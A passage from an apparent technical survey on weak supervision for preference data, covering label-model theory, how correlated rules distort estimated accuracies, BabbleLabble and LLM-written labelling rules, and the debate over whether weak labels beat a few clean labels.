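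The theorem's conditions matter more than its constant. The simplified version assumes that each rule covers 30% to 50% of examples and is right on 80% to 90% of its votes, though Ratner and colleagues say other ranges would also work. The votes and the true labels must follow the independent model exactly, for some set of accuracies and coverages. Once the votes are known, the text must contain no further information about the label. The training algorithm must also come close to the best model it could find.

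Preference data will often violate the condition about the text. Whenever readers care about a quality that no rule measures, such as factual accuracy in the Nebraska example, they learn something from the text that is missing from the votes.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, prove a similar result without assuming that the model is exactly right. Their error bound has an extra term for the mismatch between the model and the data, and collecting more unlabelled pairs does not shrink that term.

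### Finding three accuracies from agreement alone

Fu and colleagues also replace the search for the most probable accuracies with a short calculation, which makes it easier to see where the information comes from. Suppose for now that no rule abstains, and write $\lambda_i$ for the vote of rule $i$. Define

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y] = 2p_i - 1$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs. The product $\lambda_i Y$ is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong, so $a_i$ is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin toss. The correctness, figures and list rules have values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

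Now multiply the votes of two rules. Because $Y^2=1$, the product $\lambda_i\lambda_j$ equals $(\lambda_i Y)(\lambda_j Y)$. If the rules' errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_j] = a_i a_j$$

The team can measure the left side without any labels, because it is the share of pairs on which the two rules agree minus the share on which they disagree. The correctness and figures rules agree on 62% of pairs and disagree on 38%, which gives 0.24. The correctness and list rules agree on 56%, which gives 0.12, and the figures and list rules agree on 54%, which gives 0.08. With three equations and three unknowns,

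$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24\times 0.12}{0.08}} = 0.6$$

which is an accuracy of 80% for the correctness rule. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the figures rule and 0.2 for the list rule.

The formula doesn't give the signs, because three rules that were wrong on 80%, 70% and 60% of pairs would agree with one another as often as three that were right on those percentages. Fu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the rules are better than chance on average. This assumption could fail on preference data, since a stated reason can predict the opposite preference, as readability seems to do. If most of the rules were wrong more often than right, the method would reverse the labels.

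With more than three rules, each suitable group of three gives its own estimates, and the method takes their mean or median. When a rule can abstain, $a_i$ becomes $\text{coverage} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$ for that rule. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, treating abstentions as random votes lowered performance by 25.6 points, so it helps to let rules abstain.

Preference pairs suit the method better than most data. The derivation only holds if each rule is equally accurate whichever label is true. A rule that compares two scores meets this condition when the responses appear in random order. Random order also makes the two labels equally common, so the team doesn't have to estimate how often each occurs.

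The weakness of preference rules is a more serious obstacle. Three rules that are each right on 55% of pairs have $a_i=0.1$, so any two of them agree on 50.5% of pairs, and the estimates depend on the half a percentage point above chance. To estimate $a_i$ to within about a quarter of its value, the team would need roughly 120,000 pairs on which all three rules vote. For rules that are right on 80% of pairs, fewer than 100 would be enough. Fu and colleagues' error bound also grows quickly as rules get weaker, because it contains the factor $1/a_{\min}^5$, where $a_{\min}$ is the smallest $a_i$ in absolute value. Halving $a_{\min}$ makes the bound 32 times larger.

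Estimating the rules' weights helps when the rules are reasonably accurate. In Fu and colleagues' tests, models trained on labels merged using these weights scored 92.3 on detecting spam comments, against 88.3 for models trained on majority votes. On finding married couples in news articles, the scores were 49.6 and 19.3. The spam task is probably closer to preference data, because its two labels are about equally common. The models trained on merged labels also outperformed the label model on four of seven tasks, because they could learn from features that the rules ignored.

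### Merging the votes on one pair

Given the accuracies, Bayes' rule turns each pattern of votes into a probability. On the pair at the start of the section, the correctness rule votes for the first response and the others vote for the second. If the first response is better, the probability of these votes is $0.8\times0.3\times0.4=0.096$. If the second is better, it is $0.2\times0.7\times0.6=0.084$. The odds are 8 to 7 in favour of the first response, even though most of the rules vote for the second.

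| Votes for the first response | Votes for the second response | Probability that the first is better |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, figures, list | None | 93% |
| Correctness, figures | List | 86% |
| Correctness, list | Figures | 72% |
| Correctness | Figures, list | 53% |

The merged label matches the correctness rule in every row, so combining these three rules is never more accurate than using that rule alone. The team can still use the label model to see which rule to trust, and how much to trust it on each pair.

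Suppose we add a fourth rule that counts list items slightly differently but always votes as the list rule does. A label model that treats the two rules as independent multiplies the odds that the first response is better by another $0.4/0.6$, which lowers them from 8:7 to 16:21. The probability that the first response is better drops from 53% to 43%, so the label changes even though the new rule adds no information.

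Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give a more extreme example with three judges. A model that assumes the judges are independent has the correct accuracy for each one, yet gives the wrong label a probability near 1 because it treats redundant agreement as additional evidence.

### When two rules measure the same thing

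In the example of the copied list rule, the label model at least started with the right accuracies. Dependence does more damage when the model has to estimate them. Suppose the team has the correctness rule, with $a=0.6$, and two rules that prefer the longer response, one counting words and the other counting characters. Each length rule has $a=0.4$, and they always vote alike. The correctness rule's product with each length rule averages 0.24, as before, but the product of the two length rules averages 1, because they never disagree. The formula gives

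$$\hat a_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times0.24}{1}}=0.24,\qquad \hat a_{\text{length}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times1}{0.24}}=1$$

The estimated accuracy of the length rules is 100%, when it should be 70%, and the estimate for the correctness rule is 62%, when it should be 80%. Every merged label now matches the length rules, with a probability of 100%. The correctness rule and the length rules disagree on 38% of pairs, and the merged label is wrong on nearly two-thirds of those.

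The formula can go wrong even when the two length rules aren't exact copies. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of pairs. Once they agree on more than 62%, the formula ranks both above the correctness rule. Those four extra percentage points can easily arise in preference data, where longer responses also tend to contain more figures, list items and examples.

Language-model prompts have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine language models from seven families made the same mistakes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that they were worth is

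$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors. With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.391$, this comes to 2.18. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On a set of preference pairs, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact figures may be out of date.

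Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave both methods the correct answers. A team that writes ten prompts about tone may therefore get only two or three useful votes from them, however well it combines the results.

### Agreement on something other than quality

A team could remove every near-copy and still end up with the wrong signal. For example, suppose three rules count figures, list items and worked examples, and pick the longer response on 80%, 70% and 60% of pairs. Their departures from length are independent of one another and of quality, and the longer response is better on 55% of pairs. The rules then agree with one another on 62%, 56% and 54% of pairs, the same rates as for the correctness, figures and list rules in the earlier calculation.

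The label model will estimate accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. These are the rules' accuracies at detecting length, but their accuracies at picking the better response are 53%, 52% and 51%. The votes would have the same distribution if the rules detected quality with the estimated accuracies, so neither more unlabelled pairs nor a better algorithm could show whether the signal the rules share is length or quality.

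Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, address this by adding hidden factors to the label model, so that it can account for judges agreeing for reasons other than quality, such as length. They tested it with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. The table shows how often the merged label matched the human preference on five of their datasets. "Weak supervision" in the table means a label model without these hidden factors.

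| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Weak supervision | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 57.5% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 57.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

On the two PKU datasets, the standard label models did 13 to 15 points worse than majority vote. Shared errors would explain this, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On Summarize the same models did about 10 points better, so it is hard to predict from the method alone whether estimating weights will help.

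CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all five datasets. But another version, CARE-SVD, scored 54.3% on SHP, well below majority vote, and a team without human labels could not have known which version to use. CARE also requires identifying which hidden factor represents quality. By default, this is the factor that accounts for the most shared variation among the judges. If most of a team's rules respond to length, that factor will presumably be length. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of examples that people have rated.

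### Modelling, merging and anchoring

The label model can account for dependence between rules. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two rules are near-duplicates, that one corrects or reinforces the other, or that they never vote on the same example. Near-duplicates are likely to agree anyway, so once they are declared, the model gives their agreement less weight. On a task of finding diseases in text, these declarations raised the F1 score by 2.3 points.

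Other methods look for dependencies in the votes themselves. Bach, He and colleagues did this in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) and gained an average of 1.5 F1 points. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015), Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues detected strongly dependent classifiers without labels and corrected the estimates of their accuracy. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) describes another way to learn dependencies from unlabelled votes. These methods can find two length rules that duplicate each other, but they can't show whether a signal shared by all the rules is the one the team wants.

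Modelling too many dependencies can also make the trained classifier worse. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) used 135 rules that look for words or phrases in film reviews, such as "worth" and "not worth". They used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies and added these to the label model. The first few helped very slightly, but adding more made the classifier worse, by up to 8 points across their two datasets on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples. They advise starting with few dependencies or none, and comparing label models on a small labelled set. This advice suits rules that are nearly independent, but rules about response length and layout probably depend on each other more than that.

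Merging duplicates is simpler. The team measures how often each pair of rules agrees and combines any that measure the same thing. In the length example, this leaves one length rule and the correctness rule. Two rules are too few for the calculation. Fu and colleagues have a fallback, but it relies on one label being more common than the other, which doesn't happen when the responses are in random order. The team would need a third rule that measures something different.

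The most reliable remedy is to have people label some pairs. In the length example, where the label model rates two rules as perfect, ten labelled pairs would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one mistake. For the rules that count figures, list items and examples, 50 labelled pairs would usually be enough to show that the best one is well below 80% accurate. Checking whether it is better than chance would take many more, because measuring an accuracy of 53% to within three points requires over 1,000 labelled pairs on which the rule votes. With that many labels, the team could fit the weights directly, for example with a logistic regression on the votes, which would give two identical rules no more combined weight than one.

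Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, reach a compatible conclusion by theory and simulation. A labelled example is worth a constant number of unlabelled ones when the label model is correct, and more when it is wrong, because unlabelled data then carry a bias that labelled data do not. Human labels should be especially valuable for preference rules because these rules share many signals.

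### What counts as the true label

All of this assumes that each pair has one true label. If annotators disagree about which response is better, $Y$ could mean the response a particular person prefers, the one most people prefer, or the one an expert would pick after careful checking. Kohli takes the majority of 100 annotators as the correct answer, but also notes that earlier research found human disagreement to be systematic, not just noise. The label model defines $Y$ only as whatever hidden variable best explains why the rules agree.

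This can have odd results when people want different things. Suppose half of a team's annotators like full answers and half like short ones, and the team writes three rules that favour full answers and one that favours short ones. The brevity rule mostly disagrees with the others, so its estimated $a_i$ is negative, and the label model counts its vote for a response as evidence against that response. With three brevity rules and one for fullness, the labels would favour short answers instead. The result depends on how many rules the team writes for each view, not on how many annotators hold it.

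A weak label of 53% describes how uncertain the model is about a single answer, not the share of people who would prefer the first response. If groups of annotators have clearly different tastes, a team could estimate the rules' accuracies separately against each group's labels, though this would multiply the number of labels it needs.

Inconsistent annotators also make rules look less accurate than they are. Suppose one human label in five is wrong, as the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* might suggest. A rule that matches people's settled preferences on 80% of pairs would then agree with only 68% of their recorded choices, assuming the rule's errors are independent of the annotators'. This noise may partly explain some of the low accuracies that researchers have measured on preference data.

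### Ranking more than two responses

Developers often generate several responses to a prompt, and a rule can rank all of them, for instance from longest to shortest. Treating every possible ranking as a separate label soon becomes unmanageable, because five responses can be ranked in 120 ways. Shin and colleagues instead extend weak supervision to rankings by measuring the distance between them with Kendall tau, which is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. If the true ranking is A, B, C, D and a rule gives A, C, B, D, the distance is 1, because only B and C have changed places.

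Their label model assumes that a rule is less likely to produce a ranking the further it is from the true one:

$$P(\lambda_i \mid y) \propto e^{-\theta_i\, d(\lambda_i,\, y)}$$

Here $y$ is the true ranking, $\lambda_i$ is the ranking from rule $i$, and $d$ is the distance between them. The parameter $\theta_i$ is higher for more accurate rules and 0 for a rule that ranks at random. To estimate it, Shin and colleagues convert each ranking into +1 or −1 votes, one for each pair of items. Four responses make six pairs, so the rule in the example is right on five votes and wrong on one. The three-rule calculation then works much as before. The merged ranking has the smallest total distance from the rules' rankings, with more weight on accurate rules. If all rules have equal weight, this is the Kemeny rule, the ranking equivalent of majority vote.

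Shin and colleagues tested the method on groups of five films, using average ratings on the website TMDb as the true ranking. Three rules ranked the films by their ratings on other sites. A model trained on the merged rankings produced rankings at an average distance of 0.227 from the true ones, about the same as a model trained on all the true rankings (0.228). Majority vote did equally well, since all three rules were good. Adding three poor rules raised the distance to 0.250 with majority vote and to 0.244 with the label model. Weighting the rules reduced the harm from the poor ones, but leaving them out was still clearly better.

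## Experiments on text classification: explanations compared with labels

Good weighting can't make up for poor rules, so much depends on whether people's explanations produce good ones. The first direct test was BabbleLabble, a system that turns written explanations into labelling functions. Hancock and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, which compared classifiers built from 30 explanations with classifiers built from up to 10,000 ordinary labels.

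### How BabbleLabble worked

Each task was to decide whether a sentence states a particular relation between two highlighted names. In the Spouse task, the names were people in news articles and the relation was marriage. In the Disease task, the relation was a chemical causing a disease, and in the Protein task, it was a kinase (a type of enzyme) acting on a protein. Annotators labelled a sentence and explained the label in another. For example, one news sentence described a woman who received a tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The annotator explained that "her husband" is within three words of the second person's name.

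A parser then turned each explanation into a program. It used 200 hand-written templates for phrases such as "X is before Y", and it could skip words it did not recognise. It returned every reading that the templates allowed rather than choosing the best one, and most of these readings were wrong.

Filters removed most of the wrong readings without extra labels. One filter ran each candidate rule on the sentence the annotator had explained, and dropped the rule if it did not give the annotator's label. Suppose the explanation says that "his wife" comes right before the second name. The parser might read "right" as "immediately" or as "to the right". Under the second reading, the rule checks for "his wife" after the name instead of before it, so it fails on the annotator's sentence. Other filters dropped rules that gave every sentence the same label, or that duplicated or closely tracked another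 rule. If several readings of one explanation were left, the system kept the one with the lowest coverage.

| Task | Candidate rules from 30 explanations | Correct readings before filtering | Rules left after filtering | Correct readings after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 156 | 10% | 19 | 84% |
| Disease | 102 | 23% | 28 | 89% |
| Protein | 122 | 14% | 20 | 85% |

Each explanation could contribute at most one rule, and 11 of the 30 Spouse explanations contributed none. When the parser failed to find a correct reading, it was usually because its templates didn't cover the phrasing, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" instead of "X comes before Y".

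The surviving rules voted on 5,500 to 22,000 unlabelled sentences, depending on the task. A label model merged the votes into weak labels, which were used to train a simple classifier, a logistic regression on words and grammatical structure.

### Thirty explanations against thousands of labels

On average, 30 explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels. The table gives F1 scores for classifiers trained on the explanations or on different numbers of labels.

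| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 50.1 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
| Disease | 42.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 41.9 | 44.5 | – |
| Protein | 47.3 | 42.1 | 51.0 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Average | 46.6 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 40.8 | – | – |

For the same annotation time, explanations gave better results than labels on all three tasks, but the margin varied widely. On Spouse, it took more than 3,000 labels to match the performance of 30 explanations. On Protein, it took only a little more than 150, and 1,000 labels did far better than the 30 explanations. Hancock and colleagues describe annotation with explanations as 5 to 100 times faster, but they base these figures on the number of explanations and labels needed. An explanation took twice as long as a label, so annotation was closer to 2.5 times faster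 on Protein and somewhat over 50 times faster on Spouse.

The Spouse result is probably due in large part to how rare married couples were in the data. Only 8% of the sentences were positive, so a random batch of 60 would contain about five positive examples, too few for a classifier to learn from. An annotator who mentions "her husband" in an explanation supplies a clue that would otherwise take many labels to discover. Preference pairs don't have this imbalance when the responses within each pair are randomly ordered.

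The source of the explanations also matters. Ten graduate students new to the system wrote those for Spouse, and people with expertise in the field wrote those for Protein. The Disease explanations were English translations of labelling functions that earlier researchers had written in Python, rather than spontaneous reasons, so the Disease result mainly shows that the parser could translate them back. The annotators also received a list of the concepts that the parser supported, with an example of each. Free-text comments on chatbot responses would be much harder to parse.

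### Why imperfect rules were enough

The filters were essential. Without them, the average F1 fell from 46.6 to 31.2, about the same as training on 60 labels, and the Spouse score fell from 50.1 to 15.7. Better parsing made almost no difference, since replacing the parser's output with correct translations written by hand raised the average only to 46.8.

Rules that came from misread explanations but passed the filters were usually close to the correct ones. On average, their accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that of the correct rules. In one case, an annotator had said that a word starting with "improve" appeared before the chemical. The intended rule checked the beginnings of words, while the misread rule looked for the same letters anywhere in the preceding text. Both were right 84.6% of the time.

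Some wrong rules were more accurate than the ones the annotators meant. The researchers took correct translations of the explanations and changed one element at a time, and in 57% of cases they found a more accurate rule. One explanation said that "husband" occurs right before the first person's name. Taken literally, this rule was 13.6% accurate. Changing "first" to "second" raised its accuracy to 66.2%, presumably because phrases like "her husband Gordon" tend to follow a mention of the wife. The annotator had noticed a useful word but generalized wrongly from its position. The search used the test set and could try several variants of each rule, so luck must explain some of the improvements. But gaps as large as this one are hard to attribute to luck, and they suggest treating a stated reason as a starting point that can be refined into a better rule.

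The final classifier also made up for gaps in the rules. It scored 4.3 points higher than the label model alone, partly because it picked up phrases that nobody had mentioned. On the Disease task, one of its strongest clues was the phrase "could produce a" appearing between the chemical and the disease.

The rules can instead be given to the classifier as extra features, with training only on the labelled examples. This averaged 37.1, or 42.3 with perfect parsing, against 46.6 when the rules were used to label new text. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the unlabelled sentences, which the feature method could not use. Adding more of these sentences improved the classifier even when the number of rules stayed the same. That is encouraging for preference data, because a developer can generate new pairs of responses cheaply.

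### Language models as parsers and rule writers

A parser with 200 templates suits a narrow task, but it would take a lot of work to extend it to every way of praising or criticising a response. Papanikolaou (2021), in *Teach me how to Label*, trained T5, a general-purpose language model, to translate descriptions of rules into Python. He collected labelling functions from public code repositories and wrote descriptions of them, giving 193 pairs. The best model scored 0.39 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, and reproduced the original function exactly in about 5% of cases.

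Neither figure measures whether the functions worked, because programs with different code can do the same thing and one wrong word can make a program do something else entirely. Papanikolaou did not train a classifier on the resulting labels. BabbleLabble's results suggest that a mediocre translator could be good enough if each rule then had to pass a test on its own example.

In *ScriptoriumWS*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules. They used Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming, and tested it on WRENCH, a public benchmark of datasets with hand-written labelling functions that lets researchers compare methods on the same rules. The Codex rules covered far more text than the hand-written ones. The share of text that received a label rose from 40.5% to 100% on a dataset of spam text messages and from 25.8% to 100% on a version of the Spouse task.

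This is partly because some of these rules didn't abstain when they should have. One rule for YouTube comments returned "spam" if the comment contained "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and "not spam" otherwise. The prompt included an option for uncertain cases, but the rule never used it. On YouTube, the hand-written rules averaged 82.6% accuracy, while rules from the basic prompt averaged 64.6%. On news topics, the averages were 81.7% and 56.5%.

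Huang and colleagues then combined the two sets, using the Codex rules only for texts where all the hand-written rules abstained. The table shows the scores of classifiers trained on the combined labels, averaged over five ways of merging votes. For the last column, they put the ideas behind the hand-written rules into the prompt in plain English, which is the closest match to supplying annotators' reasons.

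| Dataset | Hand-written rules only | With Codex rules, basic prompt | With Codex rules, people's heuristics in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (accuracy) | 75.5 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Yelp (accuracy) | 72.2 | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| YouTube (accuracy) | 79.3 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| AGNews (accuracy) | 82.4 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| SMS (F1) | 60.3 | 63.9 | 55.3 |
| Spouse (F1) | 20.3 | 24.3 | 17.8 |

Rules from the basic prompt helped on three datasets and hurt on three. When the prompt included people's heuristics, only IMDb improved, possibly because Codex applied good heuristics to cases where the people who wrote them had sensibly abstained. Current models write much better code than Codex did, but that may not fix faults like those in the YouTube rule, which is valid code but uses poorly chosen words and fails to abstain.

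### What a few labels can repair

Testing rules on labelled examples can catch such faults. The rule-repair program of Li, Gilad and colleagues, which added the exception for "one star", also worked on rules written by GPT-4o. One of these rules marked text messages as legitimate if they contained words such as "call" or "message", which are common in spam. The program corrected the rule's output. It used at most 150 labelled examples per dataset, and it helped as often with GPT-4o's rules as with those from an older program.

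How much repair helped depended on how the votes were merged. The accuracy of labels from majority vote rose only from 68.5% to 69.0%. Labels from the Dawid–Skene method rose from 56.6% to 67.2%, and those from FlyingSquid, the software for Fu and colleagues' three-rule calculation, rose from 61.9% to 68.8%. After repair, all the methods were within about two points of each other. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from stopping the label models from giving too much weight to the wrong rules.

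The number of labels also somewhat understates the labelling needed. The researchers chose their examples so that the merged label was wrong on half of them. If merged labels are 80% accurate, a team would have to check about 375 examples to find 75 mistakes. It could use all of those labels to train a classifier directly, which raises the most serious objection to this line of work.

### The "Weaker Than You Think" critique

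Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Weaker Than You Think* that methods for learning from weak labels usually rely on clean labels too. Researchers use a validation set of correctly labelled examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In WRENCH these sets can be large, with 12,000 examples for news topics and 2,500 for film reviews. Zhu and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers trained models on those examples instead.

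One study tested five weak supervision methods on eight WRENCH datasets, using the same pretrained language model throughout. Without clean validation labels, none of the methods did better than the weak labels they had learned from. With those validation labels, every method improved, but a model trained directly on the validation set beat all five in almost every case. On most of the classification tasks, 10 to 20 clean examples per class were enough to outperform one of the best weak supervision methods.

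Zhu and colleagues also tried a fairer use of rules, training on the weak labels first and then continuing on the clean ones. With 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. They also note that writing rules takes people who know both the subject and how to program.

The objection applies to BabbleLabble, though less than one might expect. Its experiments used between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples per task to choose the classifier's settings, both for explanations and for ordinary labels. As a rough estimate from the earlier table, training on those examples would have easily beaten the 30 explanations on Protein and come close to matching them on Disease. On Spouse it would probably have fallen well short, since even 3,000 labels scored 8 points lower than the explanations. A modern pretrained model would change all these numbers and would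 probably learn much more from a few labels than the 2018 logistic regression did.

In one of the critique's experiments, Zhu and colleagues varied how often the clean labels agreed with the weak ones. Performance was best at around 50% agreement and dropped substantially above 70%. For anyone who still wants to use rules, clean labels are most useful where the rules are wrong, because they show the model which patterns it learned from the rules to unlearn.

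### Replies: harder tasks and better rules

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced the critique's results but argued that the old benchmarks were too easy. They measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with training that also uses rules. It was below 200 on four of six WRENCH tasks. They then built a new benchmark of harder tasks, including sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories and Amazon reviews into 31. The crossover point was above 1,000 on both.

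These findings are closer than the titles of the two papers suggest. A thousand labels over 77 categories is 13 per category, which is within the range Zhu and colleagues reported. Over the 31 categories of Amazon reviews, it is 32 per category. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to count labels in total or per category, and preference labels fall into only two categories.

The size of the benefit matters as well as the crossover point. The table shows results for three of the harder tasks, using weak labels from a majority vote. ChemProt covers relations between chemicals and proteins, MASSIVE18 covers requests to a voice assistant, and Claude9 covers unfair clauses in terms of service.

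| Task | Clean labels | Clean labels only | Weak labels, then clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (accuracy) | 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| | 401 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| | 1,607 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| MASSIVE18 (accuracy) | 127 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| | 508 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| | 2,033 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| Claude9 (F1) | 12 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

On ChemProt and MASSIVE18, the rules helped a lot at first but hardly at all by the end. Claude9 is the exception. Like the Spouse task, it has more than 90% of its examples in one class. The author who wrote its rules was a law student working from only 24 examples. Rules seem most useful when the interesting cases are rare and an expert knows what they look like. In preference data, safety problems might fit that description better than general helpfulness does.

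Better rules also raised the crossover point. After consulting a doctoral student with relevant expertise, Zhang and colleagues changed some of the ChemProt keywords and revised seven rules to account for the distance between the two names. The accuracy of the merged labels on the examples they covered rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover point measured by F1 doubled from about 800 to 1,600. Rules are also easier to reuse on new material than manual labels. Zhang and colleagues applied their English voice-assistant rules to Chinese and Japanese requests by translating the requests into English, and the crossover points were again above 1,000.

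*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) helps explain why a crossover happens. It used a model that handles images and text to supply weak labels for medical images. On one dataset, performance with weak labels levelled off at about 0.84 on AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for film reviews. Clean labels alone reached 0.832 with 50 labels and 0.868 with 100. Adding weak labels improved the model by up to 0.267 below the crossover and made it worse by up to 0.096 above it. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, the crossover came at 250 to 500 clean labels.

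If the same holds for preferences, the results will depend heavily on how accurate the rules are. Rules as weak as those for HH-RLHF would probably level off at a low score, and a modest number of human labels could do better. Training on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards should limit the harm. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the rules at worst made almost no difference.

Newer systems that write labelling rules have not settled whether rules work better than labels. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* compares several of them with a small neural network trained directly on a few labelled examples, between 18 and 1,800 per dataset. The network beat one earlier system based on language models on seven of the eleven datasets and another on ten. The paper's system, EXPONA, beat the network on ten datasets and tied on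 the other, but the median gain was only about two points. Many of EXPONA's rules are small classifiers trained on the same labelled examples, so its success is only partly evidence for rules that people could state or check.

### When people write the rules themselves

These experiments mostly count labels and leave out the time people spend writing rules. In *DALL*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed 36 people with computing backgrounds as they labelled restaurant reviews by the opinion expressed about the food. One group labelled the reviews by hand, another wrote rules in Snorkel, and the rest used DALL, a system for building rules without writing code. The Snorkel group's accuracy rose sharply at first, then more slowly, and ended clearly below that of the group labelling by hand. There were only 370 reviews, so each rule had few to label in return for the effort of writing it.

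DALL did about as well as hand labelling on the same reviews. It selected reviews where rules conflicted, no rule applied or a trained model had low confidence, and used a language model to suggest labels and new rules for them. In a follow-up test on news articles, a version without these features stopped improving, and participants said it kept showing them items that their rules already covered. The same would probably happen if a team collected reasons for preferences on random pairs. After fifty comments about length, another would add little, so it would make more sense to ask annotators about pairs that the existing rules can't decide.

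### What carries over to preferences

The filter that made BabbleLabble work is easy to apply to preference data. If an annotator prefers the response about protein because "it gives actual figures", a rule that looks for diagrams will abstain on that pair, and the team can drop the rule. The filter is weaker when a rule based on a wrong reading always votes, because that rule will pick the preferred response half the time by chance. A team could make the filter stricter by running each rule on several pairs for which annotators gave the same reason. With five such pairs, an unrelated rule that always votes has about a 3% chance of passing all five.

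Keyword rules rely on recurring phrases, which are harder to replace. News articles often call married couples husband and wife, so a keyword rule will find many of them. But even in ordinary reviews, people express opinions without using the expected words. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* describes a Yelp review by a customer who found a shop closed to the public although its sign still gave opening hours. The customer was obviously annoyed, but rules listing phrases such as "rude staff" and "terrible" abstained. Much of what people like or dislike in a chatbot's response is similarly hard to detect with keywords.

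A prompt to a language model can detect some of these qualities, but it cannot supply the right answers that made these experiments clean. Most readers would agree on whether a sentence says that two people are married, so the researchers could use the majority verdict of three crowdworkers as the truth. When a rule disagreed with that verdict, the rule was nearly always wrong. A preference label is a less reliable test of a rule, because annotators make mistakes and differ in what they want.

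## Experiments and company reports on preference data labelled by hand-written rules

Hauptvogel and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct test of hand-written rules on preference data. They wrote rules, merged the rules' votes with Snorkel's label model, trained reward models on the resulting labels, and checked how often those models picked the response that the original judge had preferred. The rules came from correlations and GPT-4's suggestions, not from annotators, so the study tests how well rules can label preferences but not whether people's reasons make good rules.

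### Rules found by comparing responses

In samples from all four datasets, the chosen responses were longer and harder to read on average. They also had lower lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), more numbers, and a more positive tone, as measured by a tool that scores words for sentiment. For the text patterns, the researchers asked GPT-4 for expressions that might be typical of good or bad responses, such as lists of pros and cons or admissions of uncertainty. They kept the patterns that were common enough and appeared at least 10% more often in either the chosen or the rejected responses.

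The table shows how often each rule was right when it voted. The last row shows the accuracy of the merged labels on the same pairs.

| Rule favours | HH-RLHF | MT-Bench | UltraFeedback, original scores | UltraFeedback, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 52.4% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 67.4% |
| Harder text | 52.7% | 60.5% | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Lower lexical diversity | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
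| More positive tone | 52.4% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| More numbers | 53.3% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 71.7% |
| Better text patterns | 54.4% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Fewer offensive, harmful or obscene words (three rules) | 57.3–60.0% | – | – | – |
| Merged labels | 53.2% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 66.0% |

The word lists were the most accurate rules on HH-RLHF, but each applied to less than 5% of pairs. Merging all the rules with the label model was little better than using the length rule alone. The length rule, with a random choice whenever it abstained, would have been right on about 52%, 69%, 57% and 67% of pairs in the four datasets. The label model was about one percentage point more accurate on two of them and less accurate by about a point or less on the other two.

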